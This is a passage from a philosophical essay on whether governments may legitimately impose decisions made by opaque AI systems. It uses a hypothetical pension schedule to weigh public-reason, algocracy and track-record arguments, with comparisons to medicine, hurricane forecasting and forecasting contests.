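**Reasons for part of the schedule.** The officials can defend 31 of the 40 retirement ages, including those for roofers and tax lawyers, but they can find no reasons for the other nine, including the one for tram drivers. The minister cannot simply delete the nine, because later retirement for tram drivers helps to pay for earlier retirement for roofers. She could replace them with ages that her officials can defend, but poverty might then fall only to 10%. Or she could keep them and tell parliament that she has no independent reason for them.

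It would be easier to exaggerate. Most of the schedule has good support, the minister believes in it, and a journalist is asking about trams. Some official will notice that trams run on rails and give a smoother ride. This is true and relevant, but nobody has checked whether it makes enough difference to justify two years' work. The obvious check is to see where else the reason would apply. Metro trains also run on rails, so if the schedule lets their drivers retire earlier than bus drivers, a smooth ride cannot fully explain the difference.

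A poor reason might well satisfy the public. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if she said she had to make copies than if she gave no reason, even though everyone in the queue had to make copies. Letting someone use a photocopier first is much less serious than giving up two years of retirement, and tram drivers have a union to examine the minister's reasons. But if only a few people look closely, an overstated justification could last for years. Rawls's requirement that officials sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient is a moral safeguard, but it does little against officials who have persuaded themselves that a poor reason is sufficient.

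**No independent reasons.** This is the hard case because the officials find nothing to support the schedule except the system's forecast. A fall in poverty to 9% would be an excellent normative reason to adopt the schedule, but the minister has that reason only if she is entitled to believe the forecast.

She also cannot tell whether the system has found something true about trams that nobody else can see or just a quirk in the data. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*, discusses a well-known model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Doctors who used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment. Anyone who knows something about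 lungs can see that this finding is suspicious, but there may be nobody who knows enough about pensions to notice a similar mistake in the schedule.

Officials could still apply the method that Babic and his co-authors suggest for Tom's queue. They could tabulate who gains and who loses, and reject the schedule if the losers were mostly poor or mostly from one ethnic group. This would rule out some injustices, but a tram driver could still ask why she should work longer when the bus driver next door does not. If the ministry had drawn lots, it could at least say that both drivers had the same chance.

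### Whether human decisions are just as opaque

The minister might reply that nobody really knows why human officials decide as they do, either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made this the basis of an influential argument. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
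2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues rely mainly on psychology and law to argue that humans are no more transparent than AI. People often misidentify their own motives and then invent respectable ones. Damaging publicity about a case seems to sway judges about as much as jurors, however hard they try to ignore it. A judge may decide what would be fair and then search the precedents for support. Even when she says how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, nobody can observe how she arrived at those weights.

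None of this stops people from giving useful reasons. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends can understand her decision without a description of her neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors want AI systems to provide reasons at the same level. A car insurer's system might tell a customer that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They object to demands for fuller explanations, such as a House of Lords committee's 2018 recommendation that Britain delay using some AI systems in important decisions until the systems could provide full explanations. They think the amount of transparency people demand should depend on the stakes of a decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. They would accept stricter standards of accuracy and fairness for machines that could greatly outperform people,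 but see no similar case for stricter standards of transparency. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that some situations do call for a double standard.

It is fair to compare one mind with one machine, but governments seldom leave important decisions to one person. Suppose a civil servant who secretly disliked trams set the tram drivers' retirement age in 1994. Her file would still contain the injury figures she used, the union's objections and her answers to them. Her superiors would have had to approve the age, a parliamentary committee would have questioned it and a tribunal would have heard appeals. People could find out whether the age was defensible without reading her mind. Adams similarly argues that people can explain doctors' decisions by the social structures in which doctors work. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial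 Regulation in the UK* compares public officials to solicitors, whose clients often accept advice without hearing all the grounds for it but can rely on the solicitor to defend it if necessary.

Zerilli and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They point out that appeals are more limited than people think. Many litigants need a court's permission to appeal, and appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe. Working in a group makes people give reasons, but those reasons may be no better than the one at the photocopier. They also say that if a committee is more transparent than a single machine, this only shows that the comparison is between unlike things.

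The evidence about appeals and groups shows that institutions are imperfect, but it doesn't show that they add nothing. The remark about unlike things suggests putting the machine inside an institution too, which the ministry could certainly do. Lazar thinks that officials can explain a decision by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and what rationale they gave, without analysing anyone's private motives, and that automated systems could in principle meet the same demands. The ministry can document the pension system's data, its tests and the officials who approved it, but the rationale is missing. A tribunal in 1994 could ask whether the injury figures supported a gap of two years. A tribunal hearing the tram drivers' case against the new schedule could ask a similar question only if the officials had found reasons of their own. Otherwise, it could ask only whether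 the system was generally reliable.

### Keeping to the reasons one gives

The reasons people give also affect what they do next. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has in effect announced a rule. She knows her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone with even less experience the following week, so she will probably try to follow it. Even if her stated reason was a poor explanation of the rejection, it can become a good predictor of how she will treat the next applicant. Philosophers of mind call this mindshaping.

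Some of the evidence comes from experiments often cited to show how poorly people know themselves. Psychologists asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice, and explained a choice they had never made. But when they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another experiment, researchers misled participants about which side of a political question they had taken. Many adopted the opposite view and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

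This is some reason to think that people go on to act on the reasons they give. But the participants kept to views they had been tricked into holding, so keeping to a reason does not make it a good one. Choices between photographs also do not show how reliably pensions officials keep to their stated reasons. People seldom accuse one another of abandoning their stated reasons, but that may be because they keep to them or because nobody has compared their later decisions with their earlier ones.

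Even so, if a human official tells the tram drivers that they must work longer because trams are easier on the back, they can predict that she will treat metro drivers similarly, and complain if she does not. They could not do this with an explanation from a tool like LIME, because the tool has no influence over the model whose output it describes. If it wrongly reports that a prediction of reoffending was due to a defendant's age when ethnicity was the real factor, the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer intervenes. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) warns that treating such explanations as reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on them too much. Buijsman also cites experiments in which people who had seen common kinds of AI explanation were no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases.

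Systems that write fluent reasons on request are a harder case. When a language model states a reason, that reason becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next words, so it may or may not influence what follows, at least within one conversation. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, observes that a language model's explanations can contradict the facts or its other outputs, and can appeal to whatever principles suit the occasion. His argument is conceptual, and he gives no figure for how often this happens. A new conversation will not include the earlier reason unless someone has stored it for the model to use. Criticism from tram drivers will not make the model more consistent next year unless its developers act on it.

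The ministry could test how consistently its system's recommendations match the reasons given for them. Suppose the stated reason for tram drivers retiring later is that their work is easier on the back. In 200 fresh sessions, officials could give the system altered data in which one occupation has more or fewer back injuries, and record whether the recommended retirement age moves in the direction the reason implies. If it did so 190 times, citizens could use the reason to predict the system's recommendations, whatever process produced them. The stated reasons would then serve some of the purposes that human reasons serve, without any sense of commitment behind them.

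But the pension system could not pass a strict version of this test and still produce the same schedule. If its ages always followed from a page of reasons, anyone could calculate them from that page, and by assumption no page gives the right ages. Restricting the system to its summary would make it simpler and perhaps less accurate. Systems that are merely opaque may lose less accuracy, since the studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

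The minister can still apply her own reasons consistently. If she tells parliament that tram drivers must work longer because they have fewer back injuries, she commits the ministry to treating other occupations the same way. The system will calculate a new schedule next January without regard to what she said. If it then gives metro drivers, who have as few back injuries as tram drivers, an earlier retirement age than bus drivers, she will have to overrule it, find a relevant difference between metros and trams, or admit that back injuries were not the reason.

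## The arguments that unexplained decisions are illegitimate

Suppose the minister keeps the nine retirement ages for which her officials could find no reasons, including the one for tram drivers. A law can be unfair and still legitimate, so the tram drivers' complaint might be only that the ministry has treated them badly. But there are two arguments that the ministry may have no right to impose these ages at all. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure made one in 2021, based on Rawls's idea of public reason. Danaher made the other in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), arguing that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them.

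### Maclure's argument from public reason

Binns (2017) had already applied public reason to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. By his definition, a bank is accountable to a loan applicant if it owes her a justification for refusing the loan and may face a penalty if she finds the justification inadequate. But the bank and the applicant may judge adequacy by different standards. Using the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while using the applicant's would let someone who distrusts all statistics reject even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns would make the bank justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept. Those standards also limit what applicants can demand. For example, someone whose religion used to help him rent a flat cannot complain when a new scoring system ignores it, because other tenants could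 not accept his religion as a reason for favouring him.

Maclure's argument leads to a stricter demand:

1. An organisation whose decisions affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities must have reasons for them that are publicly available and that those people can accept.
2. An organisation that cannot explain how its AI system reached a decision has no such reasons to give.
3. So an organisation that automates such decisions must be able to explain and justify them.

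A reason is acceptable in this sense if it is at least compatible with a political conception of justice, so the tram drivers need not agree with it. Maclure wants the law to enforce the conclusion. Rawls kept his own duty of civility out of the law to protect free speech, but requiring a ministry to document its reasons hardly restricts anyone's speech.

The first premise seems too broad. A dating site's choice of whom to introduce may affect people's wellbeing more than any pension rule, yet Binns notes that nobody protests when such sites sort people by gender and sexuality. Rawls demanded public reasons because citizens use the state's power to coerce one another. The premise is therefore strongest for government decisions that people cannot refuse, such as the pension schedule. Binns would also hold companies to public reason, though he allows that governments may face stricter standards.

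The ministry might say it has already met the demand, because parliament debated the pension and discrimination laws that govern the system. Binns has two replies to this kind of objection. First, legislators cannot foresee everything an automated system will do, so people may discover a breach of the law only when somebody has to account for the system. Second, having to give an account forces an organisation to state its goals and the limits on how it pursues them. A ministry that told its system only to minimise poverty might not realise it had failed to rule out a retirement age of 80 for dentists.

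### What medicine requires of opaque tools

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Michael Da Silva, who writes about law and medical AI, argued in 2023 that Maclure's demand could mean two things, and that neither gives a good reason to ban opaque tools.

The demand for an explanation might be a demand to know how a system works. Medicine has never required this for lithium or paracetamol, and the rules on informed consent generally require doctors to disclose risks, benefits and alternatives, not mechanisms. Medicine relies instead on a series of checks. A new AI tool usually begins in clinical trials, which ethics boards supervise, and if it counts as a medical device, regulators review its safety and effectiveness before anyone can sell it. Where the state pays for health care, officials may then compare its costs and benefits with those of other treatments. Doctors who use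 it must still follow professional guidelines. Each stage provides reasons for or against using the tool that don't depend on an account of how it works.

Alternatively, Maclure might be demanding reasons for allowing people to use the system. Opaque tools can meet that demand by passing the same checks. But then Maclure does not disagree with the defenders of opaque tools, who never denied that somebody must justify the use of such tools.

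Da Silva imagines a tool that has done well in tests on varied groups of patients and continues to do well with new data, but an analysis of which inputs matter most gives bizarre results. He would leave the tool on the market and treat the oddity as a question for researchers. Odd results can reveal real danger, as they did with the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, so his position may seem reckless. But that model had only learned from old records. A trial in which doctors acted on its advice would presumably have exposed the mistake, though some patients might have been harmed first.

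Maclure and Da Silva reach different conclusions but share a view of institutions. Maclure rejects the defence of opaque AI that human minds are opaque too, because courts, reviews and other institutions supply reasons that individuals cannot. He also allows that institutions may often deal with unexplained AI more reliably than technical tools can. Da Silva accepts the point about institutions but turns it against Maclure, arguing that institutions that can vouch for lithium can also vouch for an opaque diagnostic tool.

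This seems right for most of medicine, but it does not carry over easily to pensions. A trial in which 70 of 100 patients recovered gives the next patient a reason to take the drug, because she and her doctor both want her to recover, and she can refuse it if she disagrees. The tram driver cannot refuse her retirement age, and the schedule makes her work longer partly for other people's benefit. Tests might convince her that poverty will fall to 9% without giving her any reason why she should be the one to work longer for it. She is asking for a reason for this decision, and Da Silva's two readings cover only an account of the mechanism and a reason for permitting the system.

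Da Silva does consider political decisions, including the rationing of health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a widely used standard for such decisions. Officials must make their decisions public, base them on relevant reasons that the people affected can be expected to accept, and hear appeals, and regulation must ensure that they do so. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can meet this standard, since committees that follow it already pay for drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. But a committee that funds lithium can explain why it funded lithium rather than hip replacements. If an incomprehensible system had made that choice, the committee could publish only the system's record. Funding opaque products, which the standard clearly permits, is different from letting an opaque system do the rationing. Da Silva's own conclusion is also modest,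 since he defends at least the lower-risk medical tools and wants regulators to test them more strictly.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) also separate justification from transparency in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that justifiable algorithms serve procedural fairness at least as well as transparent ones, and are better at helping people avoid bad outcomes and challenge decisions. The point about challenges is persuasive, because a tram driver could do little with a printout of the system's two million considerations, but if the ministry told her that tram work was easier on the back, she could show that it was not. The reason has to be about tram drivers, though, so a certificate that the system had passed its tests would not be enough.

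Unexplained decisions make it harder for people to plan. *The Right to Explanation* bases the right on informed self-advocacy, the ability of people to look after their own interests with adequate knowledge of how an institution will treat them. Suppose a 45-year-old bus driver is thinking of moving to the trams. She can look up this year's retirement ages, but the system will calculate new ones every January, and nobody can tell her what would make them change. A justification of this year's schedule helps her plan only if the ministry will stand by it next year.

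### Whether citizens have a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people generally have such a right. They distinguish a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from them.

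The pension schedule suggests how a right grounded in public reason could run into all three problems. Officials can defend 31 of the retirement ages with their own evidence, so citizens already have public reasons for those, and an account of the computation would add little. For the other nine, there is no explanation citizens could follow. And if citizens mainly want to know whether the schedule discriminates, they will probably learn more from a statistician's comparison of how it treats different groups than from an explanation of one tram driver's retirement age.

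The objection that an explanation is impossible is weaker than it looks. Patients at a hospital without a qualified surgeon still have a claim to one, and the hospital should send them elsewhere. Similarly, the ministry could respect a right to an explanation by setting the nine ages in some other way. Poverty might then fall by less, which is a serious reason to doubt that citizens have the right, but this is a separate objection from impossibility.

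Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more of automated decisions than of similar decisions in science policy. A government might set fishing quotas with a complicated model of cod stocks, for example, and few people think it owes every trawler owner an explanation of the model. This is a good argument against singling out software, but it is weaker when the system is incomprehensible, because marine biologists can explain the cod model and rival biologists can check it for mistakes.

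They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. It is hard to see how anyone could count these cases. If the tram drivers must work longer because immigrants seldom appeal, and only an explanation would reveal this, nobody will count their case unless an explanation is given. Rarity also doesn't rule out a right, since most people never need a defence lawyer but everyone should still have a right to one.

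Public reason may not require an individual right. The minister's duty of civility is to justify the schedule to citizens in general, and she can do that in a speech to parliament, without writing to individual tram drivers. Karlan and Kugelberg could accept that she has this duty and still deny that each tram driver has a right to an account of how the system reached her retirement age. Maclure's conclusion is also about what organisations must be able to do, and the part about justification could still hold even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right about explanation.

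### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's argument does not depend on Rawls. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. Algorithms shape what people do in an algocracy, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. He intends the word to be neutral, without implying that machines have seized power. He worries less about privacy than about opacity, by which he means something close to incomprehensibility.

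He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of rule by those who know most:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of decision-making procedures.

Amazon's warehouses show how the second premise might come true. People have traditionally stored similar things together so that anyone who knows the system can find them. Amazon instead stocks some warehouses by "chaotic storage", in which software tags each item with a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so a kettle may sit between a novel and a pair of boots. This apparently wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers know why the company does it, but none of them could keep track of the shelves, and they have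 to follow routes plotted by the software. Danaher fears that public administration could go the same way, as governments adopt one useful system after another until people can no longer follow the whole.

The warehouse is a better example of dependence than of illegitimacy. A worker who doesn't understand her route can still see whether the item is on the shelf, and nobody has a right to have the goods arranged in a particular way. Danaher knows that the stakes are different in government, so he thinks citizens are entitled to more than the warehouse workers have.

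Danaher thinks that governments fail to respect citizens as moral equals if they coerce them on the basis of a general rationale alone, such as that a system picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. In his view, citizens must also be able to examine and criticise the factors that make the system succeed, though they do not need an extremely fine-grained understanding of them.

This standard suits the pension schedule well. The general rationale "it reduces poverty" would be equally true of many schedules in which tram drivers retired earlier, so it gives a tram driver nothing to dispute. Danaher's own example is less convincing. Tax authorities run by humans have long kept some of their methods for choosing audits secret, because evaders would exploit them. Few people conclude that audits are illegitimate, presumably because an audit only begins an inquiry. Before a taxpayer has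 to pay more, an inspector must show what she failed to declare, and she can contest the finding in court. A general rationale seems sufficient where officials must still support the final decision with reasons that people can follow.

The second premise is not inevitable either. Danaher thinks governments will find it hard to build understandable systems, for much the same reasons that Lazar gives for their opacity. Binns replies that many automated systems use simple models such as decision trees, and that people may overestimate the problem even for complex ones. He adds that if a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, we may decide that the justification fails by default. So governments have some choice about how much comprehension to give up, although a simple model may be less accurate.

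Citizens can also participate in a decision without understanding it. Before the system designed a schedule, the ministry could ask an assembly of citizens how many extra years of work for some people they would accept in exchange for a given fall in poverty. The citizens would help make the most important choice, even though they could not follow the later calculation. Conversely, the ministry could publish a ten-line rule that everyone understood without having given anyone a say in it.

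### Why Danaher rejects both resistance and accommodation

Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up their algorithms. Resisting them would be difficult, because data-collecting technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it, but his main objection to resistance is moral. Algorithms can find patterns in financial records that understaffed tax offices miss, and the money they recover pays for public services. They may also be fairer than human officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, and suggests that some people dislike it because they could rely on human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since software can reproduce human biases, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them.

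He then considers ways to keep the algorithms and restore people's ability to take part. When he wrote, European law already required human review of some automated decisions. Review does not work if the reviewers cannot understand the system. If they can, citizens and courts will have to take the word of a few experts, which he sees as replacing rule by algorithms with rule by experts.

In 2013, Danaher defended the idea that drugs or implants that improved everyone's thinking might close the gap between citizens and experts. He now objects that such enhancement would not help either group understand a system that sorts billions of pieces of data in ways unlike human thought. Other reformers want citizens to record what officials do, which they call "sousveillance", or watching from below, but recordings that may reveal an official's lies cannot show how an algorithm works.

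Citizens might instead use their own AI assistants to interpret the government's algorithms. Danaher replies that individuals lack the large datasets that governments and companies control, and that most would depend on someone else to build the assistant. He also notes that the best chess at the time came from teams of humans and computers, but that top players could be a disadvantage to their teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. If good partnerships depend on deference to the computer, assistants could make citizens more passive.

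Danaher's worry about deference looks more serious now that AI assistants are common and the strongest chess programs no longer need human partners. A tram driver can ask an assistant why she must work two years longer than a bus driver, but at best it can give her another clear summary that leads to the wrong ages. Danaher also discusses merging human minds with machines, but he considers this highly speculative and doubts that the idea of an individual citizen would survive it.

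His most hopeful suggestion combines two of these measures. The law would limit governments to systems that experts can understand, and enhancement would raise everyone else to the experts' level. The legal limit may be enough on its own. If Badano and Bonotti are right that citizens only need to have had the ability to learn to follow the experts, ordinary education already meets that condition.

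Danaher concludes that society may have to accept a loss of participation for the sake of other benefits, which fits his view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. He argues that if only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be legitimate whenever it made verdicts more accurate, and that if only procedures mattered, a respectful process could justify a plainly harmful decision. But if good results can compensate for a loss of comprehension, it is misleading to say that legitimate procedures *must* allow comprehension. Comprehension counts in a procedure's favour, but a large enough benefit might outweigh its absence. On this reading, Danaher has shown that the nine unexplained ages reduced the ministry's legitimacy, but not by how much.

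### Complex human policy and the duties of officials

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argued in 2022 that Danaher's first premise has awkward implications for complex policies designed by humans, and for social justice. Few citizens could say how their country calculates disability benefits, and many legislators vote on pension bills they have not read in full. If policies that people do not understand are illegitimate, much of the welfare state is illegitimate too. Simplifying it would not always help, because people have different needs, and a rule short enough for everyone to understand may treat a blind roofer and a healthy lawyer alike.

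Danaher admits that citizens already depend on experts, but he calls this a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could. He thereby concedes that existing democracies fall short of his standard. He could better reply that the standard only requires procedures to "allow" comprehension. A benefits officer can explain a claimant's payment to her line by line, even if no one person knows the whole benefits code. That procedure allows comprehension, although most people never make use of it. The pension system doesn't, because no number of appointments would help the tram driver understand it.

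*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions why opacity should matter at all, and argues that it makes government illegitimate only by causing violations of duties and rights. A minister who keeps her reasons secret, for example, may be breaking a duty to answer to the public and denying citizens the chance to contest her decisions. But algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The standards people use to judge human rulers therefore apply with less force to algorithmic ones, and anyone who thinks that rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

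This is a useful correction to Danaher, because it explains why opacity is harmless in the warehouse, where it violates nobody's rights. It is less helpful for the ministry, because the minister still has duties to tram drivers when she uses software, even though the system has none. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they make decisions about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties are partly epistemic (what decision-makers believe about people) and partly practical (how they act). A minister who signs the schedule without knowing whether anything about tram drivers supports their retirement age has arguably not considered them at all.

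The doubt is harder to answer if the system itself decides and the ages it sets become law without any official's approval. Parliament still passed the statute that allows this and can repeal it, so its members are answerable for leaving the system in charge. There would be no human duties left to violate only if nobody could repeal the statute, and then the obvious complaint would be that nobody controlled the law rather than that it was hard to understand.

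### Which decisions the arguments apply to

After these replies, Maclure's premise about public reasons still holds for decisions that a government imposes on people, especially when it burdens some of them to benefit others. His premise that such reasons require an explanation of the system is true only where officials need that explanation to rule out a bad reason, such as the tram drivers' reluctance to appeal. Danaher's demand for comprehension is most plausible if it means that someone must be able to follow the main factors behind a decision and that ordinary citizens could learn to do so.

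These weaker premises have different consequences for different uses of an opaque system:

| Use of the system | Are good test results and a general rationale enough? |
|---|---|
| Helping a doctor to diagnose a patient | Usually, because both want the patient to recover and she can refuse treatment |
| Choosing which tax returns to audit | Probably, if inspectors must prove what a taxpayer owes and the selection does not discriminate |
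| Setting retirement ages | No, because people cannot opt out and some lose so that others gain |
| Deciding whether to release a prisoner | No, because he loses his liberty and needs to know what he can dispute |

A poverty forecast does not fit neatly into the table, because it imposes nothing on anyone by itself, and the minister can still give her own reasons for how she divides the burden. But for the nine ages that her officials cannot defend, the forecast is the only reason she can give. Maclure's argument implies that she should not impose those ages unless the system's record is itself a reason that tram drivers could accept.

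## Whether a record of success can stand in for reasons

For the nine retirement ages that her officials cannot defend, the minister has only the pension system's record to offer. An argument that turns this record into a public reason would go as follows:

1. Citizens share an aim, such as reducing old-age poverty.
2. Public evidence shows that the system's recommendations reliably serve that aim.
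3. If public evidence shows that a source reliably serves an aim citizens share, its recommendation is a reason that all of them can accept.
4. So "the system recommends it" is a reason that all citizens can accept.

People can follow this argument without grasping two million considerations, and philosophers have defended similar arguments for medical AI. Buijsman describes a view called computational reliabilism, on which a doctor may trust an AI system's chemotherapy dose because the process behind it usually gives the right dose. Its defenders require more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test, but they would not count it as reliable, because experts know that faces are a poor guide to crime. Experts know of no comparable objection to the tram drivers' retirement age, nor of anything in its favour.

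### Where a record is enough

Hurricane forecasting satisfies the premises about as well as anything could. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and in 2026 it added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blended forecasts that its specialists consult. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

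Nobody can explain in a few sentences why the model forecast that the hurricane would hit Florida, but a mayor who relied on it to order an evacuation could still give residents a reason that all of them could accept. None of them wants to be caught in the storm, and the forecast has no effect on the storm's path. They can compare the model's past forecasts with the paths that storms took, and they will know within days whether this one was right.

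Even so, the record supports only the forecast. The mayor still has to judge whether a 20% chance of landfall justifies emptying a hospital. The forecasters also do not rely on the record alone. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists therefore decide which models best capture a particular storm and examine live data from aircraft and satellites that the AI model does not use.

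Forecasting contests are another favourable case. The platform Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI programs questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the programs cannot copy them, and scores everyone once the answer is known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A citizen who understands neither team's reasoning can still see that the programs have caught up or nearly caught up.

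However, how good a record looks depends on how it is measured. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions that both teams answered, but the teams' average scores were close because many of the programs' wins were by larger margins. It also depends on what the program is compared with. *The copier line*, an analysis of a benchmark called ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market price available to them, although the best AI programs were roughly level with elite human forecasters. A ministry could therefore truthfully describe such a program either as a match for elite forecasters or as one that had never clearly improved on a publicly available market price.

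Mathematicians can accept a machine-checked proof without relying on a record of success. To check the AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematician can run a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every line passes, it does not matter that the proof may be too long for anyone to understand, or that the agents may have made many mistakes on the way to it. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the program cannot check whether the theorem's formal wording captures what mathematicians meant.

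A program could also check a few facts about the pension schedule, such as whether any retirement age exceeds 70, or whether contributions will cover payments if people live as long as the ministry assumes. It could not confirm that poverty will fall to 9%, because that depends on what millions of workers and employers do.

### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London published an influential defence of unexplained medical AI in 2019. Doctors have long used drugs they could not explain, and London adds that explanations can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because a theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A patient is better off with a treatment that works for unknown reasons than with one that is convincingly explained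 but does not work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed whose illness the more accurate system would have detected.

London adds the condition that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task on which it has been tested. In London's view, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was good at predicting who would die under the usual care, but not at identifying who needed that care. By the same standard, tests of how well the pension system forecasts poverty do not show that it is good at choosing retirement ages.

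Lazar thinks the medical comparison persuades people because medicine has three features that government often lacks. Researchers can measure how well a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. He contrasts this with a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that the defendant would be rearrested if released. Nobody can check that prediction, because the defendant stays in jail.

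This may exaggerate the difficulty a little. Some judges release more defendants than others, so researchers can compare similar defendants who were assigned to lenient and strict judges. But this comparison would show at most how often the program is wrong about a group, and it would require assumptions about which defendants are similar.

The pension system does badly on all three features. The ministry could try the schedule in a few regions first, but the full effect on poverty would take decades to appear. Citizens have some reason to distrust a ministry that saves money whenever people retire later. And the schedule lets roofers stop earlier partly by making tram drivers work longer, so there is no single interest for it to serve.

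### How much a record can show

Even 60 recommendations without a failure, a much better record than the pension system's, would not show that a system hardly ever fails. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and failures are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. A system with a 5% failure rate would therefore have a 4.6% chance, or about one in 22, of producing a perfect record.

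Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 60 attempts that limit is 5%, which would mean two bad retirement ages in a schedule of 40. The system would need about 300 successes in a row to bring the limit down to 1%, and few governments will ever carry out that many pension reforms.

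By a similar calculation, the system's actual record of 17 accurate forecasts in 20 tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 34%.

These calculations are also valid only if each recommendation is a separate test. If the ministry adopted all 60 during the same economic boom, they might have succeeded for the same reason and might all fail in the next recession. The strength of the evidence would then be closer to that of one success than that of 60.

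The rule also doesn't cover new kinds of policy. It assumes that the next recommendation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is false if the 61st gives tram drivers and bus drivers different retirement ages and none of the first 60 did. Buijsman cites a study of 758 management consultants. Those who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did 40% better at developing new products than those who worked without it, but 23% worse on business problems that depended on context the model lacked. Current models are far more capable, but the study still shows that success at one task can be a poor guide to performance on another that looks closely related.

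A record of success also gives no reason to prefer one system to another that has done equally well. Lazar asks whether engineers had several models of similar quality and picked one arbitrarily, even though another would have treated particular people very differently. Suppose a second pension system was also right in 17 of 20 tests, but its schedule has tram drivers retiring two years earlier than bus drivers instead of two years later. A tram driver who accepted the first system's record as a reason for her later retirement would have to accept the second's as an equally good reason for an earlier one, and she could fairly ask why the ministry had bought the first system.

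### Results that nobody can observe

A recommendation succeeds only if things turn out better than they would have otherwise. If the ministry adopts the schedule and poverty falls to 9%, the forecast was right. But wages might have been rising so fast that poverty would have fallen to 8% under the old law. Nobody can observe the same year under both laws. Economists can estimate the difference by studying similar countries, or by having some regions adopt the schedule earlier than others. These estimates are worth making, but they rest on the kind of disputed assumptions that a simple record was supposed to make unnecessary.

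Pension policy also takes decades to show its full effects. A tram driver who is 45 in 2026 will not turn 80 until 2061. By then the ministry will probably have replaced the system many times, so the system's record will be for software that nobody uses. Tests on past reforms give quicker results, but the system may have learned from its training data how those reforms turned out. Contests like those of Metaculus avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. But the questions in its spring 2026 round all had answers by May, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same programs would forecast poverty in 2061.

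Advice may also change the facts used to judge it. Buijsman notes that accuracy becomes hard to define once a system's outputs affect the society it describes. If employers learn that roofers now retire at 62, they may stop hiring roofers who are 58. Later data would then show fewer roofers working in their sixties, which would seem to confirm that roofers needed to retire early. A hurricane model's record cannot improve this way, because storms do not react to forecasts.

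### Who decides what counts as success

These problems all concern the evidence. A perfect forecaster would not have them, but its record could still fail to justify a policy. Suppose it gives each of two policies a score out of ten for reducing poverty and another for protecting jobs, and everyone accepts the scores. The last two columns show the weighted totals.

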